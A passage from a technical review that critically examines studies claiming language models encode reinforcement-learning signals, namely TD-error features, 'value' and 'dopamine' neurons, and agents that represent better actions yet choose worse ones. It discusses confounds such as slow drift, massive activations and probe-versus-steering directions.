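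A model may also make little use of the graph structure it encodes. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of structure in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. The models often failed to name a valid next word when the random walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in their own reply, although their activations encoded the graph just as well as before.

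### Slow signals and lucky matches

In all three tasks, the researchers picked the features with the highest correlations, so some of the correlation could be due to chance. The SAEs for the two reward tasks had 16,384 features in each block, or about 1.3 million in total, but only a few dozen per block varied at all, which leaves one or two thousand candidates. With 6,000 independent recordings, the best of 2,000 unrelated features would typically have a correlation below 0.05. Selection alone therefore can't explain a correlation of 0.58.

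Successive recordings from the same run are not independent, a problem neuroscientists have also had with neurons that seem to encode the values of actions. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated a Q-learner choosing between two options whose payout rates changed occasionally. They then simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted at random and had no connection to the task. A standard test classified 42% of these neurons as encoding the value of one action, compared with the slightly under 10% expected by chance. The proportion was also 42% among simulated neurons that did encode an action value.

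This happens because slow signals contain less evidence than they appear to. Suppose the value of an action rises for 100 trials and then falls for 100 trials. A neuron that happens to drift up and then down will match it closely. The test counts this as 200 separate agreements, but it is closer to two. Longer experiments don't solve the problem, because with more trials the test also accepts a weaker match as significant. The same problem occurs with recordings from real neurons. When the researchers compared recordings from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats with values from the unrelated simulated game, 23% of the neurons passed the test.

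Their solution was a permutation test, which checks whether a neuron matches the values from its own session better than those from other sessions. With this test, the proportion of apparent action-value neurons in recordings from the basal ganglia of rats fell from 32% to 3.6%. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) responded by applying several tests of this kind to a larger set of recordings, and still found action-value signals in many brain areas. They also pointed out that the permutation test can be too strict when all the sessions follow a similar pattern.

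The same caution applies to language models. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that their activations are correlated over the course of a text, while standard SAEs implicitly assume that concepts at different positions are independent. Averaging the TD error over several transitions also makes it change more slowly, which adds to the problem.

Accidental drift should be less of a problem in Llama than in a rat. Researchers record a neuron in one session, but they can follow the same SAE feature through 100 runs, and combining the runs should cancel most of the drift that they don't share. Shared drift would remain. TD errors tend to shrink as a learner improves, so a feature that simply tracks how far the game has progressed could correlate with them. The graph task is more vulnerable to drift because Demircan and colleagues took the maximum correlation for each node and then averaged over runs.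 A random walk also tends to stay in one community for a while, so the successor representation changes slowly.

They did not report a permutation test that compares each run's features with the TD errors of other runs, but some of their other controls help. In the Two-Step Task, the feature responded when rewards or transitions suddenly changed, which a steady drift would not do. In Grid World, the values of a learner with the same moves but random rewards were a worse match. For the graph, they repeated the comparison with centred kernel alignment, which compares two sets of representations without selecting any features, and got the same ranking. Slow signals could still affect that comparison, even though it avoids the problem of selecting features.

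Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein describe a second source of error that none of these controls address. They simulated a learner that adjusted its choice probabilities directly and never calculated values. The analysis misclassified 38% of the neurons that encoded those probabilities as action-value neurons. At the word "pick", Llama is about to name its next move, so some of its activations must carry information about which move is likely. A feature for "probably left" would correlate with the Q-value of going left even if Llama never calculated values. This is a bigger concern for the paper's Q-value features than for its TD error features, since a TD error depends on what has just happened and not only on which action is better.

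### Features in networks that have learned nothing

An SAE can also find meaningful-looking features in a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with randomised weights. They had another language model describe what each feature responded to, then measured how well each description identified the text that activated the feature. In many settings the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models.

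The features were different, however. Those from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, and they did not become more abstract in later layers. But even a simple feature may correlate with the TD error. The Two-Step Task prompts state the points as numbers, and a high number often means a positive error. A random network would pass on some information about those numbers, which an SAE could pick up.

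Demircan and colleagues did not report searching for TD features in Llama with random weights, a baseline that would show how much of the 0.58 correlation comes from the prompt alone. The prompt seems unlikely to account for all of it, since the correlations built up gradually through the blocks and ablating the feature made Llama play worse.

### Replications and open questions

The paper concludes that language models "implement TD learning", which is a claim about the update rule. The Two-Step Task shows most convincingly that Llama learns from delayed reward and that its play depends on a feature related to unexpected outcomes. A Monte Carlo error, or a signal that combined surprise with recent reward, could have produced similar results.

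The authors list some of these gaps as limitations, noting that their SAEs are specific to each task and that the match between Llama and Q-learning is imperfect. They also don't know which circuit produces the features, or whether induction heads play a part. The hand-built transformers of Jiuqi Wang and colleagues show what a circuit for TD learning could look like, but nobody has traced one in Llama.

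In the appendix to the conference version, Demircan and colleagues repeated most of their analyses on Google's Gemma 2 27B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. The Grid World and graph results were very similar to Llama's. Neither model played the Two-Step Task as well as Llama, and Q-learning did not predict their choices as accurately, yet their SAE features correlated with values and TD errors about as strongly. This makes it unlikely that the correlations are specific to Llama. It also means that a model can have such features and still learn poorly, so the features alone don't explain Llama's success. The replications did not include the ablations, which are the best evidence that Llama uses what it represents.

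All three models date from 2024, and there doesn't seem to be a full replication on a newer one. *Reward Is Enough* describes attention heads in Qwen3-32B that respond to reward labels, which shows sensitivity to reward but not a prediction error. Two studies from 2026 come closer to a replication. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* identifies what it calls dopamine neurons, whose activity tracks TD errors while a model works through a problem. *Represented but Not Used* finds that models can represent which action is better and still choose the other one.

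## Value neurons and dopamine neurons in models solving mathematics problems

In the two games that Demircan and colleagues gave Llama, every reward appeared in the prompt as a number of points. When a model reasons through a mathematics problem and gives an answer, nothing in the text shows whether the answer is right. If the model keeps track of reward, it has to estimate its own chance of success.

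Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) report in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* that a few coordinates of the residual stream carry such an estimate and a few others carry TD errors. They call these value neurons and dopamine neurons, after brain cells that seem to do similar jobs. A "neuron" here is a single coordinate, one of the 3,584 numbers that Qwen 2.5 7B keeps for each token.

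### Value as the chance of a correct answer

The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. The reward comes only at the end, and is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The value of a partial solution is therefore the probability that the model will finish it correctly. This depends on the model as well as the text, since a strong model can correctly finish some solutions that a weak one can't.

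Xu and colleagues motivate their search with an equation from a branch of reinforcement learning that rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied. The best policy there satisfies

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where τ sets how varied the choices are. A language model is a good policy, they reason, so it may well encode values. But the equation fixes only the difference between Q and V. Adding 0.3 to both leaves every probability unchanged, so a model could follow this policy perfectly without representing V anywhere. The paper offers the argument as motivation and not as a proof, which seems right.

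To look for values, the researchers trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on the residual stream after a given layer of the model. At the last token of an answer, training moves the probe's prediction, V, towards the actual reward. At every earlier token, it reduces the square of γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}), with γ set to 0.99999, so that each prediction agrees with the next one.

This TD learning happens in the probe. The researchers chose the rule and applied it from outside the model, so we can't infer anything about how the model works from the fact that the probe's values obey it.

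They then ranked the probe's inputs by the total size of the weights attached to them and removed the lowest-ranked. They tested whether the probe could still predict success from the last token of the problem, before the model had written anything. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a problem the model goes on to solve gets a higher score than one it fails. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

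The AUC hardly fell on MATH500 (500 competition problems) or GSM8K (school word problems), even when fewer than 1% of the inputs remained. The same happened with several other models of up to 14 billion parameters, and on tests of science questions, coding and following instructions.

A few dozen coordinates predict success about as well as the full set, but the other coordinates may also contain this information. If many coordinates carry overlapping versions of it, many small subsets could predict success about as well. Training new probes on randomly chosen coordinates would test this.

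### Prediction errors between paragraphs

For the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues estimated how much each paragraph of a solution changed the model's chance of reaching the correct answer. At every paragraph break, they had the model write several independent continuations and counted how many were correct. A paragraph's TD error is the discounted success rate after it minus the success rate before it.

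Suppose two of eight continuations succeed before a paragraph and six of eight succeed after it. The value rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so the prediction error is about +0.5. If the next paragraph contains a mistake and only one of eight continuations now succeeds, the prediction error is about −0.63.

The researchers trained a second probe to predict these errors from the residual stream and pruned it in the same way. They trained and tested it only on paragraphs with an error above 0.3 or below -0.3. The correlation between its predictions and the sampled errors again stayed about the same when few inputs were left.

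The correlation is low. For Qwen 2.5 7B on MATH500, the rank correlation averaged over all layers was 0.152 at a threshold of 0.1, 0.281 at 0.3, and 0.193 at 0.4. Some layers must exceed these averages, but the averages are well below what a clean readout of the TD error would give.

Noise in the targets is part of the cause. With eight continuations per estimate and a true success rate of one half, a paragraph that doesn't change that rate would still pass the 0.3 threshold 21% of the time. More continuations would reduce this noise but require considerably more computation.

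The threshold also makes it hard to tell whether the probe detects TD errors or just good and bad reasoning. A visible mistake usually lowers the chance of success, so a probe that only recognises mistakes will also predict negative TD errors. The two signals differ when the solution is already likely to fail. If the chance of success is 0.1 and the model makes another mistake, the TD error can be no lower than about −0.1, but a mistake detector should respond as strongly as ever. The threshold removes these paragraphs. It also removes good steps in solutions that were almost certain to succeed, where the TD error would be small but a detector of sound reasoning should still respond strongly.

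These targets also differ from a learner's own prediction errors. Xu and colleagues compare two success rates measured from outside the model, without using the model's own prediction. When the values are accurate, the errors average roughly zero over the paragraphs the model might write, so a TD learner would have nothing left to correct. Each target then shows whether a particular paragraph was better or worse than the model's usual one, which is useful to know but need not reflect an error in the model's own prediction.

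The first version of the paper used a different, weaker method. The researchers selected problems where the value probe predicted failure but the model succeeded, and problems where it predicted success but the model failed. They smoothed each neuron's activations, then took the highest peak in each unexpected success and the lowest trough in each unexpected failure. The neuron's score was the difference between the median peak and the median trough, and the 50 highest-scoring neurons in each layer counted as dopamine neurons.

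This score doesn't depend on when the peak occurs. Almost any fluctuating signal has a high point and a low point somewhere in a long answer, so a neuron that responds to displayed equations could score well. In the published examples, neuron 1517 in layer 5 peaks at key steps and dips at errors, but a few examples can't show how often it does so. The sampled success rates in the later versions are an improvement because they tie the signal to particular paragraphs.

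### Zeroing the value neurons

In an ablation experiment, Xu and colleagues set 1% of the coordinates in a single layer to zero, or about 36 numbers per token. They used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B with further training on mathematics, which solves 75.2% of MATH500 without ablation. The table gives the percentage of problems the model still solved for each way of choosing the 1%.

| Layer | Value neurons | Value neurons from a probe trained on final reward only | Wanda | Largest weights | Next-token neurons | Random |
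|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 69.0 | 48.2 | 61.6 | 76.8 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 53.6 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 77.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 68.2 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 |

Wanda is a pruning method that ranks weights by their size multiplied by the typical size of their inputs. The next-token neurons come from a probe of the same design, trained to predict the next token instead of reward. They share only 0.7% of their positions with the value neurons, compared with 0.5% for random sets.

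These controls are better than those in many papers, and they rule out that losing any 1% of a layer would ruin the model. The value neurons clearly matter, but it is much less certain that this is because they carry information about value.

One reason for doubt is the size of the effect. Removing the critic, which estimates value, from an actor-critic agent stops the agent from improving but leaves its current policy intact. A model that could no longer estimate its chance of success might waste time on bad approaches or fail to check its work, but it would presumably still solve some easy problems. A drop in accuracy from 75.2% to 1.2% (six problems out of 500) looks more like general damage.

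The third column of the table, which comes from the first version of the paper, makes this problem worse. A probe trained only on final rewards has the same prediction target as the TD-trained probe, yet zeroing the neurons it picks lowers the score by 8.8 points on average, compared with 54.9 for the TD-trained probe's neurons. The first version concluded that TD training finds neurons "more critical to the underlying reasoning process". But if performance collapses because the model has lost its estimate of success, zeroing either set should do serious damage, unless one probe predicted much less accurately than the other. The TD-trained probe does pick neurons the network can't do without, but they may be essential for some reason other than encoding value.

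Xu and colleagues also zeroed value neurons in early layers of the 14-billion-parameter model. This moved the peaks and troughs of neuron 1517, whereas zeroing random neurons hardly changed them. They take this to mean that the two kinds of neuron work together. However, this experiment zeroed 20% of the coordinates instead of 1%, and if the ablation wrecks the model's reasoning, most later neurons will probably behave differently. A stricter test would raise the value estimate at one paragraph. If neuron 1517 computes a TD error from the value neurons, its error signal should rise at that paragraph and fall at the next, a pattern that general damage would not produce.

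### Very large activations

The current version of the paper names two possible confounds. The probe may pick different neurons when the model's sampled answers differ, and very large activations could explain the ablation results without any role for reward.

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that some coordinates of the residual stream hold values as much as 100,000 times larger than others. In Llama 2 7B, these values appear in two fixed coordinates, at the first token of the text and at the first full stop or line break. They stay nearly the same whatever the text is about, so they carry almost no information about it and function as constants in the network.

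Zeroing such a constant can break almost any computation because it disrupts attention. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Sun and colleagues show that attention concentrates on the tokens with the massive values. Without those values, attention spreads to other tokens and brings in information that the head would normally exclude.

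The other reason is normalisation. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the network divides the vector by its root mean square. For a vector with one coordinate at 1,000 and 3,583 coordinates of size 1, the root mean square is about 16.7, so the ordinary coordinates reach the layer as 0.06. If the large coordinate is set to zero, they reach it as 1, which is nearly 17 times larger and outside the range the layer was trained on.

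Fixing the value neurons at their average activation, instead of zero, would test whether the model needs their signal or only a constant. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting massive activations to zero severely degrades a model, but replacing them with their average over many texts does little harm. The average keeps the constant and removes whatever varied from one problem to the next. If the value neurons carry information the model uses about how well it is doing, fixing them at their average should hurt nearly as much as zeroing them. If accuracy instead returns to about 75%, the collapse came from the missing constant.

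Neither pruning baseline is conclusive. One uses the size of the weights, so it can miss a coordinate that has a very large value in layer 5 because an earlier layer put it there. Wanda also uses activations, but a ranking based on a single layer's weights can miss what has built up in the residual stream over several layers.

The value probe's training could favour such coordinates. With γ so close to 1, every term of its loss except the last is essentially the difference between two successive predictions, and inputs that hardly change from token to token keep those differences small. A next-token probe needs inputs that change constantly, which may be why its training selected such different neurons. Training a probe only on final reward should not particularly favour steady inputs. This is a guess, but it would account for the gap between the two value probes.

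However, massive activations appear at only a few token positions, mostly near the start, while the probe reads tokens throughout the answer. The explanation therefore works only if the same coordinates also stand out at ordinary tokens, or if the probe selects them for some other reason. Xu and colleagues leave the question for future work.

A network can also depend on a few neurons for reasons that the size of their weights doesn't obviously explain. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes "keystone" neurons whose removal makes a model collapse completely. Removing the same number of neurons with the largest weights does harm but doesn't cause the collapse, and replacing the keystone neurons' parameters with those of ordinary neighbouring neurons is as destructive as removing them. Keystone neurons weren't selected for any connection to reward, but they would pass the test that Xu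 and colleagues applied to value neurons, which is whether they matter far more than neurons picked by weight size or Wanda. Passing that test therefore doesn't establish, as Xu and colleagues had argued, that value neurons aren't "simply structurally important neurons".

One possible test is whether a model without its value neurons can still recall facts. If recall survived while reasoning collapsed, that would show that removing the neurons hadn't damaged every ability, but it wouldn't tie them to reward. The blog post *Massive Activations in DroPE* reports a similar split in Llama 2 7B after disrupting unusually large values in the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where attention goes. The model's use of knowledge from the prompt fell by 94.3%, and its use of knowledge stored in the weights fell by 24.5%. These large values are different from the ones in the residual stream.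 Still, a long solution relies on what the model wrote earlier, and recalling a capital city doesn't, so damage to attention alone could impair reasoning more than recall.

### The same coordinates in other models and datasets

Value neurons tend to be in the same positions across datasets. Xu and colleagues trained probes on different datasets and measured the overlap between the resulting sets of value neurons by dividing the number of neurons the sets shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them. The overlap was consistently above chance, and it rose sharply as they pruned down to the last few neurons.

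They also compared Qwen 2.5 7B with two models that other groups had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. With 1% of the coordinates left, the overlap between the original model and each of the others was 0.28 to 0.29, compared with 0.005 for random sets. This means that about 16 of the 36 neurons were the same, where chance would give fewer than one. The two rewarded models overlapped slightly less with each other, at 0.24. Reward training therefore doesn't seem to have created these neurons from scratch.

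This overlap is good evidence that the probes detect something stable in the network, but poor evidence that they detect value, because massive activations would produce the same overlap, including the sharp rise when only the highest-ranked coordinates remain. Massive activations also stay in fixed coordinates whatever the input, and light further training would probably not move them.

The paper's wording has become more careful over successive revisions. An earlier version said that the interventions "establish three levels of evidence", namely that the value neurons are necessary for reasoning, specific to reward, and part of a coherent system. The current version says that they "offer preliminary insights", and that the comparison with the brain guides interpretation but doesn't establish a biological correspondence. It also thanks Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication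 but doesn't give the results. "Preliminary" is a fair description, because the ablations show that the chosen coordinates are important, but the link to reward still rests mainly on how the researchers chose them.

### Predicting success before the answer

Whatever their role inside the model, value neurons could help predict, before the model starts writing, whether it will answer correctly. A system could then spend more computing on hard problems. Xu and colleagues tested this with four small models on MATH500 and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

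| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 0.67 |
| Length of the question | 0.62 |
| Linear probe on the full hidden state | 0.60 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.52 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.48 |

The value neurons score highest, but the question's word count scores nearly as high. On Qwen 3.5 0.8B, word count scores higher than the value neurons on both benchmarks, 0.77 to 0.71 and 0.65 to 0.63. Much of the information a probe needs at this stage is probably how hard the problem looks, and longer problems tend to be harder.

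The comparison also slightly favours the value neurons, because their score uses whichever amount of pruning worked best, while the other methods' scores involve no such choice. One baseline is stronger than it looks. Phi-3.5-mini's stated confidence on ARC had an AUC of 0.29, so it was usually more confident about the questions it got wrong than about those it got right. Reversing the confidence ranking would give 0.71, better than the 0.63 from the value neurons.

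The AUC is mostly above 0.8 by the end of an answer. A value estimate should improve in this way as the outcome gets closer, but so would a probe that detected errors or the model's failure to reach a definite answer.

Other recent work finds much the same information without describing it as a reward system. According to Xu and colleagues, *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, 2025) used the linear probe in the table to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2026) found that the hidden states leading to right and wrong answers are easy to tell apart. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a small set of neurons that predicts when a model will make things up.

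Together, these papers make a strong case that hidden states contain information about whether an answer will be right. The labels deserve less weight, because a neuron that predicts failure can be called a hallucination neuron or a value neuron depending on what the researchers trained their probe to predict. A neuron that represents a topic as unfamiliar might qualify as both. Xu and colleagues add the claim that very few coordinates are enough to estimate whether an answer will be right, and they try to follow that estimate from one step of a solution to the next.

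### Choosing between steps

The dopamine probe can also guide generation. At each paragraph break, the model writes four candidate continuations, the probe predicts the TD error of each, and an outside program keeps the one with the highest prediction.

Xu and colleagues tested this search with Qwen 2.5 7B on part of MATH500. It solved 77.8% of the problems, against 72.2% both for random picks and for a single answer made of the most probable tokens. A stronger baseline, which favors steps to which the reward-trained model assigns a higher probability than the original model does, solved 75.0%. If the test set was a fifth of the benchmark, as it was for the value probe, the search solved about three more problems than that baseline. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search with a probe trained on MATH500 solved 94.4% of GSM8K problems, against 90.7% for random picks and 92.8% for the stronger baseline.

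These gains suggest that the probe carries information about individual steps, despite its low correlation with the sampled errors. That information need not be a prediction error, because any reasonably good detector of mistakes would improve the search. The program also makes the choices, as it did in the agent that Brooks and colleagues built around Codex.

Xu and colleagues also don't show that the model learns from a dip in a dopamine neuron, either by changing its later estimates or by becoming less likely to repeat the step before the dip. One could test for this by putting several similar problems in a single prompt. If the signal drives learning, a method that was followed by a dip in the first problem should become less likely in the next, and artificially raising the neuron's activation during the dip should weaken the effect. Xu and colleagues list this kind of steering as a next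 step.

The search shows that the model's activations contain information that would let it solve more problems, and that the model leaves some of this information unused when it writes without the search. This is partly because it produces one continuation at a time and has no other candidates to compare. It could still go back and fix a paragraph that its activations mark as a mistake, but it often continues without doing so.

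## Agents that represent which action is better and choose the worse one

Tasks with explicit options make it easier to test whether a model can identify a better step and still not take it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Aghzal and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on language models acting as agents, and found that a probe could often identify the better action just before the model took a worse one. They call this value-policy dissociation. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, all more than a year old.

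### A partly hidden grid and a simulated shop

In the grid task, the agent has 24 moves to reach a goal on a 5-by-5 grid. It can see only the four squares next to it, but a program lists every square seen so far in each prompt, along with the coordinates of the agent and the goal, so the model doesn't have to remember anything. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on only 12.6% of 1,400 maps, GPT-OSS-20B on 54.6% and Qwen2.5-32B on 58.1%. The models often got stuck moving back and forth. Qwen2.5-7B did this at least once in 81.2% of its episodes.

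The other task, WebShop, is a simulated online store. The agent gets an instruction, such as to find a dual-band streaming player for under $340, then searches, clicks on products and buys one. The reward comes at the end and runs from 0 to 1, depending on how well the purchase matches the instruction. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did best, averaging 0.509 over 1,502 tasks, against 0.293 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.250 for GPT-OSS-20B. Qwen2.5-32B bought something in only about half of its episodes, and doubling the 15-step limit barely helped.

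### What makes one action better

In the grid, the value of a move is minus the number of steps left after it on the shortest path through the map seen so far. Unseen squares count as open, which is optimistic but uses only information in the prompt. The value also assumes that the agent takes the best route afterwards, so it isn't the value of the move under the model's own policy.

In an example from the paper's appendix, the agent is at (1, 1), the goal is at (1, 4), and the agent has just discovered an obstacle directly above it at (1, 2).

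| Move | Leads to | Steps left, ignoring obstacles | Steps left on the known map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | (1, 2) | 2 | blocked |
| Left | (0, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Right | (2, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Down | (1, 0) | 4 | 6 |

The probe has to outperform a baseline, the Manhattan distance, which ignores obstacles. In this example, where the model moved right, the baseline favours moving into the obstacle and doesn't show that moving down is worse than moving left or right.

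Because the shop has no map, Luo and colleagues estimated values by sampling. At a page with several products, they clicked on one for the model, let the model finish the episode, and repeated this 40 times. The average reward is a Monte Carlo estimate of the click's Q-value under the model's policy. Its standard error can be as large as 0.08, and the researchers kept every pair of products whose averages differed at all, so in some pairs the "better" product scored higher only by chance. They found the alternative products by sampling the model's actions repeatedly, so the pairs came from pages where the model's choice varied.

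### What the probes can read

The grid probe uses a weighted sum of the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict the remaining distance for each of the four moves. The shop probe averages the activations over each of two product codes in the list of clickable items, and uses the difference between the two averages to predict which click has the higher value. Both use activations from before the model writes anything.

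The grid probe ranked the best move first in at least 98% of the test states, including many where an obstacle forced a detour. The shop probe ordered 80 to 84% of the pairs correctly. Its baseline, TF-IDF, scores each product by the words it shares with the instruction, giving rare words more weight. That score alone is a strong guide to what to buy.

A stronger and fairer baseline than Manhattan distance alone would discard moves into blocked neighbouring squares, which are given in the prompt, before comparing distances. In the example, this rule still could not choose between left, right and down, so a probe could beat it, but only by using information from more than one square away.

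To look for such information, the researchers also trained linear probes to predict the distance to the goal from every square, not just the agent's neighbours. On squares where known obstacles lengthen the route, the predictions were far more accurate than Manhattan distance. But a detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps, so Manhattan distance is off by at least two on all these squares. The probes' greater accuracy there shows that the activations contain some information about obstacles, but it is weaker evidence that the model has worked out any routes.

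The readouts may also depend partly on the small grid and the list of coordinates. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on larger, fully visible grids drawn in text symbols. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of the squares, while a non-linear one identified 75.7%. Linear probes for the distance to the goal reached an r² of 0.42 before the model reasoned and 0.47 afterwards.

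### The probe is right and the choice is wrong

The central result compares the probe with the model's most probable action in the same states. The figures are percentages of states.

| Task and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
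| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

In the grid, nearly all of the models' mistakes happen in states where the probe gets the answer right, so the information needed to avoid them is in the activations. The percentages may overstate the number of separate mistakes. An agent that moves back and forth between two squares makes a wrong move at least every other step, so if repeated visits count separately, one such episode can add a dozen errors.

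The large imbalance between the two middle columns follows almost entirely from the probe being more accurate than the model. A program that found shortest paths without looking at the activations would produce the same imbalance, so the imbalance alone does not show that the model represents the better action but does not use it.

If each shop comparison is a choice between two products, the probe and the model agree when both are right or both are wrong. This happened in 47.5 to 50.7% of cases, about what chance would give. The model's choices on these pages seem almost unrelated to the quantity that the probe reads, which is a stronger dissociation than an occasional failure to act on it. This also makes it less clear that the quantity is the model's own evaluation.

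The result for GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret because the model reasons briefly before acting, and the probe reads activations from before that reasoning. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted the same model at many points in its reasoning on a different grid task and forced it to choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, and the probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 early on to 0.92 near the end. A correct early evaluation could therefore be lost during the reasoning.

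### Pushing along the probe's direction

To test whether the decoded values can influence choices, Luo and colleagues edited the activations to favour the action that the probe ranked higher. The most direct method is to push the activations along the probe's direction, which in the grid means making the smallest edit that changes the four predicted distances by the desired amounts. This had little effect on the models' choices at any layer.

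That is weaker evidence against the model using value than it seems, because the direction that best reads a signal often differs from the direction in which the signal moves the activations. Suppose one activation is x = v + n, where v is the value and n is unrelated noise, and another is y = n. The best probe computes x − y, which recovers v exactly. When v rises by 1, x rises by 1 and y stays the same. But the smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.5 to x and subtracts 0.5 from y, so a later layer that reads only x would receive half the intended change.

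*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) warned brain researchers about interpreting such weights. The problem also arises in language models. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the internal features most closely aligned with a probe for true and false statements were not reliably the ones that drove the model's answers. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that in a vision model that counts objects, some final-layer activations revealed the count but had no effect on the answer, while some middle-layer activations affected the answer but revealed little about the count.

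### Natural Value Transport

The alternative method, Natural Value Transport (NVT), learns how activations change when values change. In the grid, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was free or blocked. For each pair i they recorded Δv_i, the change in the four decoded distances, and Δh_i, the change in the activations. In the shop, Δv_i is the difference in average reward between two products on a page and Δh_i is the difference between their activations. NVT then finds the matrix B that minimises

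Σ_i w_i |Δh_i − BΔv_i|² + λ|B|²

where the weights w_i balance the examples and λ keeps B small. To request a value change δv, the researchers add αBδv to the activations, where α sets the strength.

Because the shop's value difference is a single number, the solution can be written out:

B = Σ_i w_i Δv_i Δh_i / (Σ_i w_i Δv_i² + λ)

This direction is a weighted sum of the activation differences between better and worse products, and it closely resembles the difference between class means, a standard steering vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a range of directions between the probe's direction and the mean difference in three models, at equal levels of side effects on unrelated text. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. NVT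 could therefore be expected to steer better than the probe's direction for almost any concept, whether or not the model normally uses value to choose.

The researchers measured the effect as the rise in the log-odds of the favoured action per unit of α. They compared the NVT edit with three controls of the same size, which were the probe's direction, a random direction and a shuffled version of NVT. The shuffled control is better in the grid, where the researchers mismatched the value changes and the activation changes and then refitted B. In the shop, they only rearranged the coordinates of the finished edit, so the control is little more than another random direction.

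NVT had the most consistent effect, which was strongest in later layers. The enlarged probe edit also worked at some layers, but the pattern differed across tasks. Neither the shuffled nor the random edits matched NVT consistently, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size.

However, the strengths were far outside the natural range. Two moves from the same square usually leave distances to the goal that are equal or differ by two steps. For both Qwen models, the researchers later used α = 12.5, which sets a target relative shift of 12.5 steps on a grid where the longest direct route is eight.

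Steering had less success in the other two studies of GPT-OSS-20B. Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move, and the model chose that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Adding a sentence that endorsed the runner-up move changed the model's preference in most cases, even when its confidence had been over 95%. Arghal and colleagues copied activations from a prompt with a different correct move. Copying at a single layer changed none of 456 choices, while copying at all layers always worked. Information spread over many layers could be important to a choice even if editing one layer doesn't change that choice.

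### Steering whole episodes

In the final experiment, Luo and colleagues combined the two tools. At each decision, the probe determined which action to favour and NVT supplied the edit. The experiment measured success rates in the grid and average rewards in the shop.

| Task and model | Episodes | Unsteered | Steered | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.140 | 0.300 | 24.2% |
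| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.580 | 0.640 | 16.9% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.590 | 0.680 | 37.3% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 | 42.3% |
| Shop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 16.5% |
| Shop, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 | 55.1% |

The largest gain in the shop was Qwen2.5-32B's, from 0.358 to 0.452. Those averages cover only the 454 test episodes that included a choice between several products, the only kind of decision that the controller steers. Over all 1,502 tasks, the model averaged 0.293 without steering. If steering left the other episodes unchanged, that average would rise to about 0.321, still well below the unsteered 7B model's 0.509.

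The selection also leaves out most of the behaviour that motivated the study. Qwen2.5-32B looped in 29.4% of all its shop episodes but in only 2.0% of the 454 selected. Improving how an agent chooses between products can't help in episodes where it never reaches that choice.

The gains of six and nine successes in 100 maps in the grid experiment could be partly luck. The experiment also had no random or shuffled edits for comparison, which is a serious gap because an agent stuck in a loop may benefit from any disturbance that changes its behavior. The researchers also replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's top-ranked valid move. If they did this only in the steered runs, some of the improvement came from the probe choosing moves directly.

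The layers also don't follow a consistent order from evaluation to choice. In the shop, the probe for Qwen2.5-32B reads layer 36 and the edit goes into layer 51, as one would expect if later layers turn values into choices. But for GPT-OSS-20B, the edit goes into layer 15 and the probe reads layer 17.

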